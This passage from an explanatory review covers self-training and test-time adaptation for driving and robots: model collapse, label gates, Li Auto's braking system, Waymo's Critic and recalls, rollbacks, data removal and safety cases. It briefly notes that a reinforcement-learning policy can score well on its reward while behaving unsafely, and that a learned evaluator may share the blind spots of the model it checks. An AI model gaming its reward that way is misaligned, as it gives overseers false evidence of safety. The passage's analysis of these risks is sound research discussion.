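Their remedy, SCALAR, balances the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. It keeps the last 1,024 predictions and rescales them until every class has roughly the same total probability. Suppose there are two classes, "hazard" and "safe", and the last four scenes had hazard probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The hazard total is 0.8 and the safe total is 3.2. To make both totals 2, SCALAR multiplies the hazard probabilities by 2.5 and the safe ones by 0.625. It then rescales each scene's two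 probabilities to add up to 100%, which makes the first scene's label 73% hazard. SCALAR repeats these steps five times.

| Method and stream | Updates | Error without balancing | Error with balancing | Collapsed runs without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student, balanced | Between medium and fast | 38.1% | 36.1% | None |
| Teacher and student, skewed | Slow | 47.5% | 49.1% | None |
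| Teacher and student, skewed | Medium | 48.3% | 42.9% | None |
| Teacher and student, skewed | Fast | 86.8% | 48.1% | 2 of 3 |
| TENT, balanced | Standard | 67.5% | 66.5% | None |
| TENT, balanced | 320 times the standard learning rate | 88.3% | 67.4% | 3 of 3 |

Balancing helped most where the model was close to collapse, but it slightly raised the error on the slow, skewed stream. The hazard example suggests why. Raising a hazard prediction from 40% to 73% is useful if the model has been drifting towards "safe", but it creates a false alarm if the road is quiet. When Amar and Lindenbaum gave SCALAR the stream's true class shares, the error with fast updates fell further, to 46.1%, but a vehicle in service doesn't know those shares.

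Discarding doubtful images was less reliable. EATA, an extension of TENT, skips images on which the model is uncertain and images that resemble earlier ones. On another skewed stream, at a high learning rate, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs on its own and in none of eight with SCALAR added. Amar and Lindenbaum had switched off EATA's usual protection against forgetting, so the full method might have done better.

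#### A study without collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) got more reassuring results in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*. They tested TENT, EATA and a simpler method, BN-Adapt, on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same 15 kinds of damage to small pictures in ten classes. Over 75 combinations of damage and severity, TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 percentage points. In the hardest case, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27% to 67%. They also ran each method through 256 consecutive batches without resetting the model. None of the methods collapsed, and TENT did slightly better when two kinds of damage recurred.

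Several conditions differ between the two studies:

| | Guha Majumdar and Saha, long run | Amar and Lindenbaum, fast skewed run |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10, from a balanced test set | 1,000, with 50 supplying 84% of images |
| What produces the labels | The model itself (TENT and EATA) | A teacher that moves 10% of the way to the student at each step |
| Number of updates | At most 256 | About 11,000 |

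No experiment changed these conditions one at a time between the two set-ups, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. In Amar and Lindenbaum's experiments, the skewed stream led to collapse only when updates were fast, so skew alone was not enough. Skew was not necessary either, because TENT collapsed on their balanced stream when the learning rate was extreme. Two of their three fast, skewed runs collapsed at a learning rate that had worked well on balanced data, although part of the teacher also followed the student ten times faster.

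The length of the run probably matters too. Hoang and colleagues ran an adaptive method called RoTTA through the CIFAR-10-C test set 20 times, in a stream where a few classes dominated each batch. The method helped during the first few passes, but its error then rose until it exceeded the unadapted model's. A run of 256 mixed batches would not have revealed such a decline.

Self-labelling also accounts for little of TENT's gain on CIFAR-10-C. BN-Adapt gained 12.17 points by only recalculating the averages in the normalisation layers, without training on any predictions. TENT's entropy step therefore added about 1.1 points. Both methods reduced accuracy in a few of the 75 cases, mostly with mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original model was already right more than 90% of the time. On slightly brightened pictures, BN-Adapt lost 0.79 points and TENT lost 1.14. For a vehicle,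 recalculating averages could provide most of the benefit without the feedback that leads to collapse.

### Why confidence is a poor guide after a shift

A confidence of 93% is accurate only for a mix of situations like the one in the training data. Suppose that, of every 100 grey, crumpled objects of a certain appearance in that data, 93 were bags and seven were rocks. A model that reports "bag, 93%" for such an object is then well calibrated. If the car drives along a mountain road after a rockfall, where rocks of this appearance are 20 times as common, there are 140 rocks for every 93 bags, and the true chance of a bag is 40%. The model still reports 93% because the image looks the same.

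A 90% threshold would accept all 233 of these objects as bags, and 140 of the labels would be wrong. TENT would push the confidence towards 99% without any new information about the object. EATA's filter would still count the rock as a reliable example. In the CIFAR-10-C study, which had ten classes, EATA skipped images with an entropy above 0.92, but a 93% prediction has an entropy of at most 0.41, no matter how the other 7% is divided.

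Other kinds of shift, such as fog or sensor noise, often make a model less sure. Entropy training then favours whichever class is slightly ahead, even if that class is wrong. In Amar and Lindenbaum's fast, skewed runs, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy averaged 73 percentage points without balancing and 7 with it. A system that consults an expert only when its confidence is low would rarely have done so during the collapsed runs.

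*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, describes a method called DeYO that judges whether a prediction is reliable by destroying the shapes in the image and checking how much the prediction changes. If the model still predicts "bag" when the picture of the rock is scrambled, it was probably relying on colour and texture, and the software can leave the image out. This would catch some errors, but a rock with the outline of a crumpled bag could pass.

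### From photographs to vehicles

Image benchmarks show that collapse can happen and what makes it more likely, but not how often it would happen in vehicles. Most treat successive images as unrelated, whereas a car's camera can record the same lorry in hundreds of consecutive frames. *ADVMEM* (2025) introduces a more realistic, video-based test in which a model receives repeated images of the same tracked object under gradually changing damage. Benchmarks also usually weight all mistakes equally, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as missing a pedestrian.

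Class balance is the most worrying difference. An hour on a motorway at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames, perhaps without one pedestrian. The nearest equivalent in Amar and Lindenbaum's work is a stream that contained only 50 of the 1,000 classes. With slow updates, EATA adjusted to the smaller set, and its error fell from 51.2% to 44.2% over five passes. With faster updates, one of two runs collapsed. SCALAR's equal shares prevented the collapse but held back the useful adjustment, because SCALAR kept assigning labels to absent classes. On the motorway, equal shares would cause frames without pedestrians to be labelled as containing them. Amar and Lindenbaum call for tests on naturally occurring streams and on tasks such as object detection.

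#### Tests with driving models

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation on models that turn camera images into a planned path. The researchers added severe noise to images from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. For one model, UniAD, the noise raised the average distance between the planned and recorded paths from 0.94 to 1.38 metres and the collision rate of the plans from 0.29% to 0.95%. The researchers then measured how much of these increases each adaptation method reversed.

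Using confidence alone removed little of the added path error or collisions. TENT removed 2.3% of the added path error and 1.5% of the added collisions, and the best results from any of the five existing methods were 9.1% and 16.7%. Fang and colleagues added a second, self-supervised signal, which compares the car's current position with the position the model predicted for it a moment earlier. With both signals, the best results from existing methods rose to 15.8% and 32.8%. Part of that increase may have come from adjusting the planning layers, which these versions could also do.

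A more controlled comparison used the team's own method, with and without safeguards that limit each update and reject some of them:

| Training signal | Path error and collisions recovered, no safeguards | Path error and collisions recovered, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 11.4% and 4.5% | 1.4% and 18.9% |
| Observed motion | 13.6% and 4.5% | 20.2% and −6.3% |
| Both | 13.6% and 21.2% | 29.5% and 34.8% |

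With safeguards, the motion signal brought the plans closer to the recorded path but produced slightly more collisions than no adaptation. Matching the car's past movement does not ensure that a plan avoids other road users. Using both signals brought the plans closest to the recorded path and produced the fewest collisions, though about two thirds of the damage remained.

The motion signal also benefits from human judgement in this test, because people drove the cars that recorded nuScenes and the "actual position" reflects what they did. It would lose this advantage in a driverless car, which largely goes where the model sends it. The measured position could still reveal a skid or a badly predicted response to the steering, but not an independent driver's judgement. The signal also depends on accurate positioning. With typical errors of four metres in position and ten degrees in heading,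 adaptation no longer reduced the path error.

Fang and colleagues had five adapted models drive ten routes in a simulator with noisy images. The overall driving score rose for all five. The number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four for one model, fell by one for two others, and stayed the same for the remaining two, at seven and eight. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the team reported the best-scoring configuration where it had tried several.

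The same researchers also tested a real change of location instead of artificial noise, by training a model only on drives in Boston and running it on recordings from three districts of Singapore. Adaptation lowered the collision rate from 0.51% to 0.47% in one district, from 0.45% to 0.25% in another and from 0.10% to 0.06% in the third. But the software reset the model to its original state after each nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds, so the experiment could detect quick gains but not the slow decline that Hoang and colleagues found.

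#### Labels for later training, and robots

For training between releases, results from driving favour labels backed by some outside evidence. In the Waymo study of hindsight labelling, a small detector gained far less from its own labels than from those of a larger model with access to later frames. *UniLiPs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for laser scans, where a network did better when trained on labels that the software had checked against the scene's geometry than when trained on another model's predictions. Li Auto has used self-training for emergency braking, but with extra checks on the labels.

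Results on robots are mixed. *VANE* (2026) reports that updating a robot's control model during use helped with some tasks and harmed others, and warns that an unchecked update can leave the robot worse than before. *Juno* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure, in which a real robot arm first made 40 attempts in the changed conditions. The researchers then used the recordings to adapt the model offline, based on how scenes change as the arm moves, and kept the model fixed during the test. Success rose from 40% to 65% with noisy camera images and from 55% to 70% under changing light. The labels came from what happened next in the recordings, so these gains are evidence for self-supervision rather than for pseudo-labels, which would come from the model's assessment of its own actions.

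## Checking labels before an update and undoing bad updates

A developer has three chances to stop a wrong pseudo-label from causing harm. Software can test the label before any model trains on it, and the developer can test the updated model before it controls a vehicle. Each of these tests is called a gate, meaning that the label or model must pass it before use. Once the model is in use, monitoring can reveal a fault that both gates missed, but by then the developer has to undo an update that vehicles are already running.

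The carmaker Li Auto used all three kinds of check for an emergency-braking system. Wang and colleagues describe them in enough detail to show what each can catch.

### Li Auto's emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car when a collision is imminent. Traditional systems follow hand-written rules, such as braking when the time to collision falls below a threshold. Li Auto's engineers trained a neural network to decide whether to brake from the recent positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and the road users around it. Each training example is a window of 60 frames, and its label amounts to "brake" or "don't brake".

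Annotators had labelled about 10,000 recorded events, which gave about a million windows, 20% of them marked "brake". The fleet supplied up to a billion more windows, all unlabelled and nearly all from uneventful driving. A teacher model labelled these, and a student model trained on those labels.

In plain self-training, the teacher gets no evidence about whether its labels help. Li Auto used the human-labelled windows as an anchor set, a small set of trusted examples that steers the learning from unlabelled data:

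1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled windows.
2. The software calculates how the student would change after one training step on those labels.
3. It tests the changed student on the anchor set.
4. It adjusts the teacher towards labels that would lower the student's error on the anchors.

If the teacher's "brake" labels for parked cars make the student brake wrongly in the anchor windows, the teacher becomes less likely to produce such labels.

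This works only if the anchors are correct and resemble ordinary driving. Li Auto's fell short on both because annotators disagreed about when braking became the right action, and most of the recorded events were dangerous, unlike most driving. The feedback could therefore favour a teacher that overestimated danger, and the student would learn to do the same.

To deal with doubtful anchors, the engineers trained a preliminary model on the human labels and looked for windows that it still got wrong near the marked braking moment. They removed the labels from about 70,000 such windows and moved them from the anchor set to the unlabelled pool. This rule can also discard correct labels, because the preliminary model may have failed to recognise a real hazard. When that happens, the teacher's prediction replaces the correct human label.

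#### A gate based on time to collision

The label gate checks the teacher's labels against time to collision, which is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the teacher gives "brake" a probability above 90% but the time to collision is more than 10 seconds, the software rejects the label and penalises the teacher.

At 50 kilometres an hour, a stationary car 200 metres ahead is 14.4 seconds away, so the gate rejects a "brake" label, even one with high confidence. The grey object at dusk, 40 metres ahead, is 2.9 seconds away, so the gate accepts any label for it. Because the gate tests only "brake" labels, it can catch false alarms but not real hazards that the teacher labels "don't brake".

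A gate for missed hazards would be harder to write. A short time to collision often doesn't require braking, for example when the car ahead turns off, so a rule that rejected every "don't brake" label below two seconds would discard many correct ones. The existing gate also depends on the perception software that supplies the teacher with distances and speeds, so it can't calculate a time to collision for a rock that the software fails to detect.

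#### The risk bound

Wang and colleagues give an upper limit on the student's average loss in use, R:

R ≤ M + B × Γ + B × (1 − q)

M is the student's average mismatch with the teacher's accepted labels. Γ is the share of situations in which the gate accepts a wrong label, q is the share in which it accepts any label, and B is the largest possible loss in one situation. When the accepted label is right, the student loses only by disagreeing with it. When the accepted label is wrong, the student can lose up to B more. When the gate rejects the label, the student has no label to learn from, so the bound uses the largest possible loss, B.

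Suppose every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, so B is 1. If the mismatch is 0.2%, accepted errors are 0.1% and the gate rejects 1% of labels, the bound is 1.3%. A stricter gate might halve the accepted errors to 0.05% but reject 3% of labels. The bound would rise to 3.25%, because uncovered cases increase by 2 percentage points while accepted errors fall by only 0.05. This is why Li Auto's gate rejects only clear contradictions. In the main experiment, the software accepted more than 99% of the teacher's labels.

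The bound helps engineers think about the trade-off, but they can't use it to certify a braking system, because nobody can calculate Γ without knowing the true labels. The bound is also an average over all driving, so it can be low even if the student misses every hazard. If braking is right in one window out of 100,000, a student that never brakes is wrong in only 0.001% of windows, far below 1.3%.

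#### Safety and comfort scores

The engineers tested the models in simulation on 2,000 recorded accidents and on 6,000 safe scenes that might trigger needless braking. In an accident scene, a model scores 100 if it avoids the collision. Otherwise it scores the percentage by which it cut its speed before impact, so slowing from 50 to 20 kilometres an hour scores 60. In a safe scene, it scores 100 if it doesn't brake and loses points in proportion to how much it slows down. The safety score is the average across the accident scenes, and the comfort score is the average across the safe scenes.

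| Method | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's existing rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Human labels only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
| Plain self-training | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Anchor feedback, no safeguards | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Anchor feedback and gate | 63.3 | 96.4 |
| Full method without anchor feedback | 65.9 | 93.8 |
| Full method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

The methods that used unlabelled data had 100 million windows of it. Even plain self-training prevented or softened many more collisions than training on human labels alone, but it also braked unnecessarily more often. Anchor feedback without safeguards made the unnecessary braking much worse. Adding only the gate recovered 14.7 comfort points, the most direct evidence here that a simple check on labels can matter more than a sophisticated method of producing them.

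With the safeguards in place, removing anchor feedback from the full method lowered both scores. Moving the doubtful anchors to the unlabelled pool also worked better than deleting them. In a test of this step alone, moving them gave scores of 64.7 and 95.9, compared with 64.0 and 93.9 for deletion.

The tests replayed other road users' recorded movements, so those road users could not react to the car's braking. The full method also missed almost a third of the possible safety points.

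#### From shadow mode to the brakes

Li Auto trained the customer version on a billion unlabelled windows. For the first 10 million kilometres, the model ran in shadow mode, where the software records a new model's decisions without acting on them. People reviewed every moment when the model would have braked, and a team of experts independently checked their judgements. Correct activations outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1.

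That ratio measures how often the model was right when it would have braked. A model that recognised only one hazard in ten could achieve the same ratio, because the reviewers did not see the other nine. The label gate and the shadow-mode review therefore both miss hazards that the model fails to recognise. A developer could find some of these hazards by also reviewing moments when the new model did nothing but the driver braked hard, the old rules triggered or an impact sensor registered a blow.

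Li Auto then let the model brake. Over six months, hundreds of thousands of cars covered more than a billion kilometres. They drove 35% farther per accident than with the rule-based system, which means about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. The accident data came from drivers' reports and impact sensors.

The company gives no absolute accident counts, citing a compliance review. A 35% improvement could mean a fall from 27 accidents to 20 over the same distance, which could easily be chance, or from 2,700 to 2,000, which could not. The larger numbers are more plausible given the distance driven. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they matched the cars, drivers and periods in the comparison, so factors other than the model may explain some of the difference.

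### Waymo's learned evaluator

Li Auto's gate can detect one kind of mistake, which an engineer described in advance. Waymo's training loop includes a learned evaluator, the Critic, that checks for many kinds, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking.

Waymo first trains large teacher versions of the driving model (the Driver), the Simulator and the Critic. These are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of miles, so the company trains smaller students to reproduce their output. The large Critic supplies training signals for the small one and also builds evaluation datasets automatically. If the large Critic misses a kind of danger, the small one may not learn to flag it and the evaluation datasets may contain too few examples of it.

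Because the three share a foundation model, the Critic may overlook the same dangers as the Driver. Suppose the Driver makes 1,000 serious mistakes. If the Critic misses 10% of them at random, it misses 100. But if 300 of the mistakes come from a blind spot in the shared model, and the Critic misses all of those plus 10% of the rest, it misses 370, even though it still catches 90% of the other 700.

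The Critic can still be useful despite the shared base. A model can recognise a bad manoeuvre that it would not have avoided, especially if it assesses the drive afterwards, when the outcome is known. The Critic is also trained for a different task. How much independence remains has to be measured, and neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the Critic's miss rate. Waymo could estimate it by having people review random drives that the Critic passed, or by counting how many collisions, rider complaints and traffic citations the Critic had flagged without receiving reports of them.

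Waymo also has a separate validation layer inside the car that tests every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as a "hard backstop". Physical limits do not depend on what any model has learned, but the layer uses AI and signals from the foundation model, so it too is only partly independent.

#### The release decision

People make the final decision about whether to release an update. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. They include predicted collision rates compared with human drivers, performance in scenarios that could cause severe injury, compliance with road rules, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The review also compares the new release with earlier ones to check whether anything has got worse. According to *Safe to Deploy*,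 published by Waymo, the company applies this analysis to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new areas and vehicles.

At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each method report their results to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to the company's Safety Board. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a limit on total mileage or a gradual rollout across the fleet. The staff who document and challenge this process did not develop the methods, but they also work for Waymo.

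Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot check whether a release met them. The criteria have no fixed order of priority, and failing one does not automatically block a release. This allows for judgement when results conflict, but it also makes the strictness of the check depend on the people applying the criteria. They have blocked entire deployments over single events.

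### An update that taught cars to pass school buses

Three months after that paper appeared, Waymo released software with a fault that its reviews had not caught. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, describes the fault. Waymo's cars already moved out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could infer that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus and make the car drive on while the red lights were still flashing.

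Each part may have been sound on its own. The old feature had worked without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average. Testing the prediction model alone could have missed the problem, which appeared only when the whole system encountered a stopped school bus.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. Field monitoring identified that event without a police citation. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a correction outside its normal schedule and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

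A gradual rollout might not have exposed the fault sooner. The 12 citations came from a fleet of 3,067 vehicles over about seven weeks. At that rate, a trial on 5% of the fleet would have produced fewer than one citation in the same time. Monitoring can find events that the police miss, but rare faults still take a lot of driving to show up.

The correction did not end the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district recorded five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported violations came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no school-bus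 citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Correcting one source of an error does not remove it from the others, and at least one later incident had a different cause. In the January case in Austin, a remote agent told the car that the bus had no active signals. The NTSB also reported that five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a model that copied the surrounding traffic would have learned the wrong behaviour too.

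### Returning to an earlier version

The quickest way to repair a bad release is often a rollback to the previous version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes one by Tesla in October 2021. Tesla released an update to early-access customers late on a Saturday, and by the next morning drivers were reporting false collision warnings and needless emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it disabled the warning and braking features, restored earlier software, or did both. It released a corrected version on the Monday.

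A communication fault between two chips caused the problem, not a bad label, but the same steps would work for a badly trained model. They require the developer to know which version each vehicle runs and to keep the old versions ready to install. Disabling a feature also removes its benefits. For example, turning off automatic emergency braking prevents mistaken braking but also stops the system from preventing crashes.

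Rolling back an update doesn't help when the earlier versions have the same fault. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into motorway construction zones, in some cases at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers systems dating back to March 2022, so restoring a recent version would probably not have helped. Waymo restricted motorway driving instead. It lifted the restrictions after making operational changes, but seven more cars entered lanes under construction in May, and it restricted motorway driving again. It began to resume motorway driving on 25 June, after it started installing new software.

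Rolling back an update restores the earlier software but does not undo what the bad version has already done. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that a machine in the physical world has no refresh button and must deal with the consequences. A rollback also leaves in place the data that the bad version collected while it was in service.

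### Resetting a model that learns on board

With test-time adaptation, the model can change after every batch of images, so nobody reviews each version. A common safeguard is to restore the original parameters at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) point out that these resets happen whether or not the model is failing, and that a full reset discards useful adjustments along with the errors.

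One method checks for collapse by measuring how unevenly the model's predictions are spread across the classes. For each batch, the software averages the model's raw scores, converts the averages into class probabilities p and calculates the concentration C = Σ p ln p. With two classes, an even split gives −0.69 and a 90/10 split gives −0.33. If C rises above its running average, the software resets part of the model.

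It first resets the layers nearest the output, where errors from bad labels tend to appear first, and resets more layers the more C has risen. In a network with 15 layers, a 50% reset would restore the last eight. Training then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier conditions back towards their accumulated values, to recover some of what the reset erased.

The hardest test was a long stream of photographs with gradually changing damage. The unadapted model classified 1.27% of them correctly.

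| Adaptation method | No added resets | Full reset at fixed intervals | Partial reset when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA (EATA without its protection against forgetting) | 0.32% | 9.77% | 17.10% |
| EATA | 0.82% | 11.09% | 16.22% |
| ROID (mixes in the original model's parameters) | 12.48% | 15.41% | 22.21% |

Without resets, ETA and EATA ended up worse than a model that had never adapted. Resetting at fixed intervals prevented this, and resetting selectively did better still. On an easier stream, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 49.88% to 49.69%, while selective resets raised it to 51.41%.

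These results support resets as a defence against collapse, but 22% accuracy is too low for driving. The trigger also measures only how varied the predictions are, so it may reset a working model when the car enters a motorway without pedestrians and the predictions become less varied. Lim and colleagues argue that the running average adapts to such imbalance, and in one of their experiments even unnecessary resets improved accuracy. The trigger can also miss real failures, which is more worrying for safety. A model that labels every grey rock "bag" but otherwise gives varied predictions would not trigger a reset.

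### Removing one person's corrections

Sometimes a developer needs to remove the influence of a single supervisor, who may have corrected the robot wrongly or withdrawn consent to the use of their data. The developer then wants the robot that would exist if that person had never taken part. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) could produce this robot because it worked in simulation, where the whole history could be rerun without one of the users.

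Three scripted users took turns correcting a robot for four sessions each. One task was to carry an object through one of two gaps in a wall, and another used a robot arm. After each session, the robot trained on a mixture of new corrections, older corrections and the original demonstrations. The researchers then removed one user by different methods and measured how far the robot's actions were from the ideal robot's. A score of 1 is the difference that random variation in training alone would produce.

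When users took over control completely, replaying the training worked. The software restored the model from just before the removed user's first session and repeated the other sessions in their original order. The results were within random variation, at 0.91 on the delivery task and 0.90 on the arm. Deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one pass did worse, at 1.30 on the delivery task, mainly because it lost the order of the sessions. Two shortcuts meant to edit the user's influence out of the finished model damaged the arm's performance, and one of them cut its success rate to 2%.

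#### Why deleting a label is not enough

No method fully removed a user when people only nudged the robot. A nudge combines both actions:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × person's action

Here α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose Ann has taught a robot to steer 10 degrees to the left, Ben wants it to go straight, and α is 0.3. Ben's nudge changes the action to 7 degrees to the left, which is recorded. If Ann had never taught the robot, it might have steered 2 degrees left, and Ben's nudge would have changed that to 1.4. Deleting Ann's corrections leaves Ben's 7 degrees in the data, although most of it came from Ann's teaching.

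With nudges of this strength, replay ended at 1.50 on the delivery task and 1.69 on the arm. Pathak and Krishna also replaced each nudge with the one the user would have given the replayed robot. This hardly changed the distance, even with perfect knowledge of what each user wanted. Ann had also influenced where the robot went, and so which situations Ben saw and corrected, and no log contains the corrections he would have made elsewhere.

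Pseudo-labels are a more extreme case, because they consist entirely of the model's output. Suppose 100 images of rocks are labelled "bag", and a model trained on them labels 5,000 more rocks as bags. Deleting the original 100 leaves the 5,000, and the next model will learn the same mistake from them. If cars running that model drove over objects they should have avoided, their logs also contain situations and takeovers that would not otherwise have occurred. To repair this, the developer must find the last model from before the error, discard the labels that later models produced, and generate them again.

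After a bad source is cut off, its old corrections can keep influencing the model unless they are deleted. In another of Pathak and Krishna's experiments, a harmful user had taught the robot to prefer one gap. The robot's share of trips through that gap was 66 percentage points higher than the ideal robot's. After eight more rounds with users who all preferred the other gap, the excess was still 10 points, because each round of training reused the harmful user's corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections and continued in the same way, the excess fell to 1 point. Deletion still has to be followed by training with good corrections to replace what the model has already learned.

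#### Records that make repair possible

All of these repairs depend on records the developer made before anything went wrong. For each session, Pathak and Krishna's log stores who corrected the robot and when, the corrections, the action the robot would have taken, and the random seed and number of steps of the training update, so software can repeat the training exactly. A developer who uses pseudo-labels would also need to record which model produced each label and which gate accepted it, and one who uses field data would need to record which model was controlling the vehicle.

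Such a log contains the data of the person who asked to be removed, as does every copy of the model saved after that person's first session. The developer has to delete that data and those copies once the replay is finished. The experiments used small networks and users who never changed their minds. A fleet developer would have to replay far larger training runs and could not check the result against an ideal robot.

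Records also help when someone supplies wrong labels on purpose. A developer can limit how much any one source contributes, keep the anchor set where contributors cannot change it, and trace suspicious behaviour back to the labels that caused it. Tracing is reliable only in clear cases. When one of three users was plainly harmful, replaying the training without each user in turn identified the harmful one in 85% to 95% of runs. When six users merely had different preferences, the same method ranked their influence no better than counting each user's corrections did.

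## What regulators and safety standards require

The records that help a developer undo a bad update are also evidence for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety case holds only for a particular operating context and a stated set of assumptions.

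Most of the safety evidence for a learned component comes from testing one model with fixed parameters. Retraining produces a different model, and Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that a developer may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect the model. Under current practice, the developer therefore repeats the full assessment and writes a new safety case after each retraining, which would mean twelve safety cases a year for a fleet that retrained its model every month.

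### What a safety case needs from the labels

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a voluntary method for building a safety case. Its six stages run from defining the component's safety requirements to checking the model inside the finished system. Their worked example is a camera model that detects stop signs. The model must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

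The developer then sets requirements for the data under four headings. AMLAS deals mainly with models trained before release, so the last column below applies its headings to online training data.

| Property of the data | Stop-sign example | Online training data |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: resembles the conditions of use | The images came from Germany, so the developer removes signs not used in Britain | Usually good, since the vehicle's own sensors record the roads it uses |
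| Accuracy: correct measurements and labels | Trained annotators draw the boxes, and reviewers check a random sample | Depends on the source of the label |
| Balance: enough examples of each class | The developer merges rare wildlife signs into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs | Poor, since hazards are rare |
| Completeness: covers the range of conditions | Artificial images make up for a shortage of heavy rain | Leaves out whatever the vehicle avoids |

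Completeness is hard to achieve. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, sign damage and obstruction. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the developer needs samples of every one that can occur.

Random checks of labels also have limits. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen labels, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free labels. Even then, all the remaining errors could involve one rare hazard, such as rocks that look like bags.

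AMLAS also requires verification data that the development team has not used. These data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, even if that leaves the data unbalanced. Field recordings can supply such cases, but a developer who labels them with the model under test would only be comparing the model's outputs with its own labels.

### What changes when a reward replaces labels

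A system trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the AMLAS method into AMLAS-RL, which replaces the datasets with three plans. The first sets out how the system will train, the second how its developers will test it, and the third how an independent team will look for failures. The developers cannot see the third plan while building the system.

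AMLAS-RL applies the same four data properties to the situations the system trains in. For example, a simulator must reproduce real movement accurately and cover the operating conditions. The developers record the reward function in a log, but AMLAS-RL treats the reward as weak evidence of safety because a policy can score well while behaving badly.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal. It loses 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so one collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone.

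| Requirement | Developers' 1,000 tests | Independent team, 500 random starts | Independent team, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in no more than 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of the three requirements in a targeted test that started it close to the obstacle. It passed the general tests, and a mathematical model of its behaviour, which the independent team built from 5,000 further runs, also indicated that it met all three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise all three plans.

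A test can also easily be too lenient. An average of 15.9 steps does not mean that every run stayed below 20. The 60.2% success rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below the requirement. The 57.6% could also be a chance result from 250 runs, so the time in unsafe zones is the clearer failure.

### Updating part of a safety case

Picardi and colleagues propose transfer assurance, which would make the work of reassessment proportionate to the change in the model. The name comes from transfer learning, in which a developer keeps most of a trained network fixed and retrains only some of its layers. In the same way, parts of the safety case would stay in place while specialists reassessed the rest. The process has three stages:

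1. The developer writes the first safety case and turns its assumptions into monitors, which check during operation whether those assumptions still hold.
2. When a monitor triggers, or the developer wants to change the model, specialists assess which parts of the safety case the change affects.
3. The developer retrains the model if necessary, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS and updates the monitors.

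Suppose a safety case justifies using an object classifier with 87% accuracy on the assumption that it will meet a certain hazard only once every 10 hours. If that accuracy applies to each encounter, the classifier will misclassify the hazard about once every 77 hours. If the hazard begins to appear every two hours, it will do so about once every 15 hours. The assumption in the safety case is then false, even though the model has not changed.

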